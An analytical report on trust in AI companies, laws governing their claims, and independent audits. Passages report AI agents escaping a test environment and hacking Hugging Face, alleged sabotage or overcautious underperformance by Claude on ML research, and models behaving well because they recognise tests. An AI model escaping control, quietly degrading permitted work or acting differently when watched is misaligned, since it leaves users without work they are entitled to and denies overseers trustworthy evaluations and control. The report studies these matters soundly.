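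A survey from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that doubts about some statements can spread to others. Of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, according to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*. About 61% of that group felt that key information had been missing. But people can misjudge why they hold an opinion, and the survey covered only those who were already hesitant.

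### Trust in AI companies in 2026

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it.

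Young people are especially wary. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026).

Like the investors in the forecasting study, people can lose trust in a company without giving up what it sells. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults said they used AI chatbots.

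Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. But trust had risen over the previous two years, while the 2023 filings remained uncorrected and researchers were publishing evidence against them. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that false explanations gradually destroyed trust. Gallup's question also covers every business that uses AI, so it is only a rough guide to opinions of developers.

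Academic studies have looked more closely at trust in developers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a US survey, asked people whether they trusted AI companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. The second question is about integrity and the third about competence, but the survey averaged all three answers into one score, which can't show which of the two people doubt. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) classified Reddit posts by whether they expressed trust or distrust in AI models and their makers, and by the reasons given. This can show what people complain about, but the reasons they give may not be what caused their distrust.

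Researchers could easily test directly whether an overclaim reduces later trust. They could show some participants a company's claim that its models store no copies, and show others a version that says the models memorize some text. All participants would then read about the extraction of a Harry Potter novel and rate a new safety claim, either from the same company or from another one. Comparing the groups' ratings would show how much the overclaim reduced trust in the company, and whether it also reduced trust in other developers.

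### The statement of 18 November 2026

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics made their distrust of its safety claims public in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The statement says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the organizers' newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

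*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center for AI Safety's charges against Anthropic. The Center says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting that ability to investors as an advantage. It also says that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

All three charges concern the company's conduct and motives, so in the psychologists' terms they are allegations of a failure of integrity. None is a claim that Anthropic gave a false account of how its models work. The first is the closest, because it accuses the company of telling different audiences different things, as Stability AI did about its image generator. But Anthropic's two messages don't contradict each other, since a technology can be both dangerous and profitable. The charge is better evidence of a conflict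 of interest than of a false statement.

Stephen Casper's signature links the statement to the earlier dispute about explanations, since he had suspected in 2024 that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research. The head of the Authors Guild also signed. Their signatures don't show which grievance motivated them, and a petition can't measure opinion among people who chose not to sign. The statement's conclusion is also broad and hard to test, because it doesn't specify what standard a "safe AI company" would have to meet or whether any rival meets it.

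Investors were not deterred. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report.

In a smaller dispute the following week over how to explain a model's behaviour, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning when the model responds to a user, but that it had limited some of its latest model's research skills during training. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes users who thought such behaviour was deliberate, while the company blamed excessive caution.

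The reply was fairly candid, since it volunteered the limits set in training. But for a researcher whose work suffers, it makes little difference when the company introduced the limit. Schirano's evidence was weak because he reported that Claude would admit to "a mistake", and a model's description of its own behaviour is unreliable. Outsiders could learn more by comparing the model's results on machine learning tasks with those on other programming tasks of similar difficulty.

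### Whether wrong explanations caused the distrust

None of this evidence shows that inaccurate reassurances from AI developers reduced public trust. The vaccine experiment shows that an overconfident claim can reduce trust when people learn it was wrong, but it didn't involve AI. The polls measure distrust without tracing it to any particular statement, and most respondents have probably never heard of the 2023 filings.

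Public hostility to AI has other possible explanations. Gallup reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and The News International links the hostility with data centres, fears about work and a $17 billion settlement by Meta. Candour hasn't visibly reduced distrust either. Anthropic warned users in 2025 that a model's displayed reasoning might not reflect how it reached its answer, yet young Americans distrust its chief executive at least as much as OpenAI's. This single comparison is weak evidence, since few of them will have read the warning.

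Wrong explanations may have mattered more to the few people who follow them than to the general public. Judges, regulators and researchers read the filings and the experiments that contradicted them, and their opinion of a developer can affect its business more directly than public opinion can. The Munich court used OpenAI's "rare bug" reassurance against the company, though that doesn't show that the judges trusted OpenAI less.

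### When lower trust is the right outcome

People can trust a company too much, so falling trust isn't always a problem, although companies tend to treat it as one. In the worked example, one false claim lowered the listener's belief in the next from 88% to 72%. If the speaker is careless, only 60% of their claims are true, so 72% is closer to the truth. The listener is worse off only if the speaker is careful and the false claim was bad luck. Similarly, van der Bles and colleagues say that someone who hadn't realized a statistic was uncertain can reasonably trust it less after finding out.

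Lower trust can also lead people to demand better evidence. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Suppose an outside auditor passes 90% of true safety claims and 20% of false ones. A claim that a listener believes with 72% probability would then, if it passed, deserve

(0.72 × 0.90) ÷ (0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.20) ≈ 92%

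That is higher than the 88% the company's word supported before its first error. It depends on an auditor who can tell true claims from false ones and on a public that believes the auditor. The Pew figure for government regulation makes it uncertain that the public would.

Indiscriminate distrust does harm. A developer that discovers a real danger in its model needs people to take its warning seriously, just as the British government needed people to believe what it told them about food after 1996. If the public discounts every company's statements equally, a developer that reports its failed tests and caveats gains no more trust than one that omits them.

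## Legal duties and outside checks on what developers say

No law in the United States or the EU requires an AI developer to describe its models accurately to every audience. Some rules protect customers or investors, others cover information given to regulators, and a few newer ones concern only the risk of disaster. Whether an overclaim is unlawful therefore depends on who heard it, what it was about, and how wrong it was.

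### Customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, even if the company believed it. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. This requirement comes close to a ban on overclaiming, because the test is whether the evidence the company had at the time supports the claim. But it applies to what companies tell customers, and only the FTC can enforce it.

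Securities law forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it used machine learning on its clients' data to pick investments, but it didn't have that capability. A confident account of how an existing model works is harder to challenge, because an investor suing for fraud would have to show that the account was false, that it mattered to investors, and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that sincerely believed its overclaim would usually not be liable for fraud.

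### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over assurances about safety, using the state's own ban on deceptive business practices, the Unfair Competition Law. In July, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

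The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to reconcile with constant oversight, but it doesn't show how often tests go wrong, because the opening of the complaint doesn't give the total number of tests.

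Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

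The case should be easier to decide than one about what a model's weights contain, because OpenAI's own records can show whether anyone was watching the tests. But those records may be hard to obtain. Bonta had served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

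Other plaintiffs have sued under similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Four days before Bonta's suit, a group of non-profits sued five developers under the Unfair Competition Law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

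### SB 53 and statements about catastrophe

California also has a law specifically for AI developers, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they are following it.

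A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A false statement that a model stores no novels is unrelated to this kind of risk. A developer might break the law, however, if it falsely claimed it could read its model's internal activity well enough to catch any dangerous plan, because that claim is about managing catastrophic risk.

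SB 53 exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless overclaim could still be illegal. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger companies. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller developers of frontier models, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

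Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. Amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Independent audits that would have started in 2030 were also removed, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the final law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

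The published frameworks give outsiders commitments to check developers against. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released a coding model it had classed as high-risk (Fortune, 2026). Without a published framework, the group could have criticized the release but not accused OpenAI of breaking a binding commitment.

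SB 53's definitions were too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it the following month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

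A ban on misleading statements about risk may encourage companies to say less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with the state and publish safety frameworks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration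 Portal* (2026).

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California also exempts its incident reports, though it will publish anonymized annual summaries. Unlike regulators, the public won't be able to compare a company's public assurances with its private reports.

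On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on documents. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about their models to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The technical documentation covers the model's design, training process, data and computing power, but the Act doesn't require a memorization rate. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models.

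Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. It can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, and it can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the SB 53 maximum for one violation.

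Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That includes all four commercial models from which Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books.

### Comments to a copyright office or a parliament

Probably none of these rules would apply to a company that again told the US Copyright Office that its models contain no copy of their training data. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern other risks, and the EU Act's rule on misleading information protects EU regulators. Consumer law covers commerce, while US constitutional law strongly protects the right to petition the government. A federal criminal law punishes some false statements to government bodies, but only if the speaker knows they are false, and whether it covers voluntary comments to the Copyright Office is uncertain.

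Misleading a UK parliamentary committee can count as contempt, but Parliament itself would have to punish it and rarely does. Parliamentary privilege generally prevents courts from penalizing anyone for evidence given to a committee. If Andreessen Horowitz repeated in the US its claim that the black-box problem was solved, SB 53 still wouldn't apply, because the firm invests in developers but isn't one itself.

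The same statement may have a different legal status when a company makes it to customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's help page still said that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. A regulator could examine that claim under consumer law, but would have to show that it was misleading and affected customers' choices. The claim might affect the choice of a business worried about copyright or privacy.

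| Rule | Statements it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, California's Unfair Competition Law | Misleading claims to customers | Most submissions to government |
| Securities law | Misleading facts that matter to investors | In fraud suits, honest mistakes |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and the company's safety framework | Copyright, privacy and most explanations of how models work |
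| RAISE Act | False statements by large frontier developers, within the Act's safety rules | Smaller companies, investors and statements outside those rules |
| EU AI Act | Required documents and answers to regulators | Interviews, marketing and comments to foreign governments |

### What outsiders can test

Some developers publish memorization rates when they release a model. Ahmed and colleagues note that these reports commonly use the standard 50-token test. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta gave rates for 50-token English passages of about 0.3% for the smallest model, 0.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.1% for the largest. Such figures are far more useful than a denial, but they are averages, and the 70-billion-parameter model memorized nearly all of *1984* despite its 0.6% rate.

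Researchers could question Meta's average because they could download the model and test individual books. Commercial models are harder to check. Outsiders can send them prompts and read the answers, but in the study by Ahmed and colleagues they could not see the probability of each token. Suppose a model would complete a passage correctly once in 1,000 attempts. Anyone with the weights can calculate that probability directly. Someone who sees only answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage once:

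1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cooper and colleagues tested 27,000 overlapping passages in a short novel. Checking them by prompting would take about 81 million prompts instead of 27,000 calculations, and filters and refusals could still hide the text.

Even with access to the weights, outsiders usually can't check an average rate, because that requires a random sample of the training data, which most developers keep secret. They can only guess which works a model trained on and test it on those. They also can't check what a company found in its own searches, or whether a summary of a model's reasoning left something out.

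Ahmed and colleagues point out that in two US rulings that training can be fair use, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A company that controls access to its model therefore has an advantage when its opponents must prove what the model contains.

### Outside auditors and experts

Outside auditors could be given the access that the public lacks, but SB 53 doesn't require this. A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the company may choose those third parties and decide what they see. An audit that checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures also doesn't establish whether its public account of its models is true.

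An earlier version of California's SB 53 delayed its audit requirement to 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York State review companies' safety frameworks, as 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The state plans to involve more than 80 researchers.

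Expert review works best when a claim comes with evidence that the experts can check. Suppose a developer announces that its model has found a new attack on an encryption method, and publishes a mathematical proof. A computer can confirm that the proof is correct, but cryptographers still have to judge whether the attack threatens the encryption that people use, because the proof may apply only to a simplified version of the method.

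The cryptographers could make that judgment from the proof alone, without seeing the model's weights, but a claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies comes with no such proof.

### Why interpretability should not decide alone

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against making a model's approval depend on whether researchers can explain its internal computations. Regulators might want such a test if they can't rely on a developer's word. The paper accepts that internal evidence can reveal failures that other tests miss. But knowing how a model works doesn't establish that a hospital is using it for a suitable task, that anyone is monitoring the results, or that patients can challenge a mistake.

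Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should approve particular uses of AI rather than models in general, because AI's abilities are uneven. In one field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Konrad and colleagues add that societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

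Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well its answers reflected that information.

They propose scoring each use of AI on six requirements: a defined purpose, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a route of appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each requirement scores 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't, and the lowest score decides:

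result = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A system that meets five of the six requirements averages 83% but scores 0, so it can't go ahead. The rule prevents strong test scores from making up for a lack of monitoring, which is a common gap. A 2024 review found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US (9%) had documents that included a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

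Konrad and colleagues' argument against relying on interpretability alone is sound. However, few regulators now demand a full explanation of a model, and the paper's examples from medicine and credit show regulators working without one. The comparison with surgeons is weaker. Surgeons have broadly similar minds and long careers, so experience with earlier surgeons helps examiners predict how a new one will behave. A developer can replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in unfamiliar ways.

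Critics also object that only interpretability could detect a model that hides its aims. Konrad and colleagues agree that it may provide the most direct evidence in such cases but deny that it is enough. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 support both points. Researchers needed internal evidence to discover that the model behaved well because it recognized the tests, but they had to observe its behaviour to learn how often it misbehaved.

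### Captured or superficial reviews

Outside auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit can decline to hire them again. Experts also move between companies, research groups and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system that trusts companies to manage risks while government verifies their claims. By the time the report appeared, one of its authors had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another author worked for the California agency that receives developers' incident reports. These moves, which the report disclosed, show that companies and regulators recruit from the same small pool of experts, but not that the report's advice was biased.

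Honest reviews can also be shallow. New York City requires a bias audit of software that helps employers choose staff, but Konrad and colleagues note that rejected applicants have no meaningful way to challenge the result. Models may also behave differently during an audit if they can recognize a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

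Companies may ignore a bad result from an outside test. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically hold back a model that hadn't passed independent safety tests, according to 張.

The value of an audit depends on how often it rejects false claims. In the earlier example, a listener believed a safety claim with 72% probability, and the approval of an auditor who passed 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones raised this to 92%. If a lenient auditor passes 80% of false claims, its approval justifies a belief of only

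(0.72 × 0.90) ÷ (0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.80) ≈ 74%

Anyone who mistook the lenient audit for a thorough one would still believe the claim with 92% probability.
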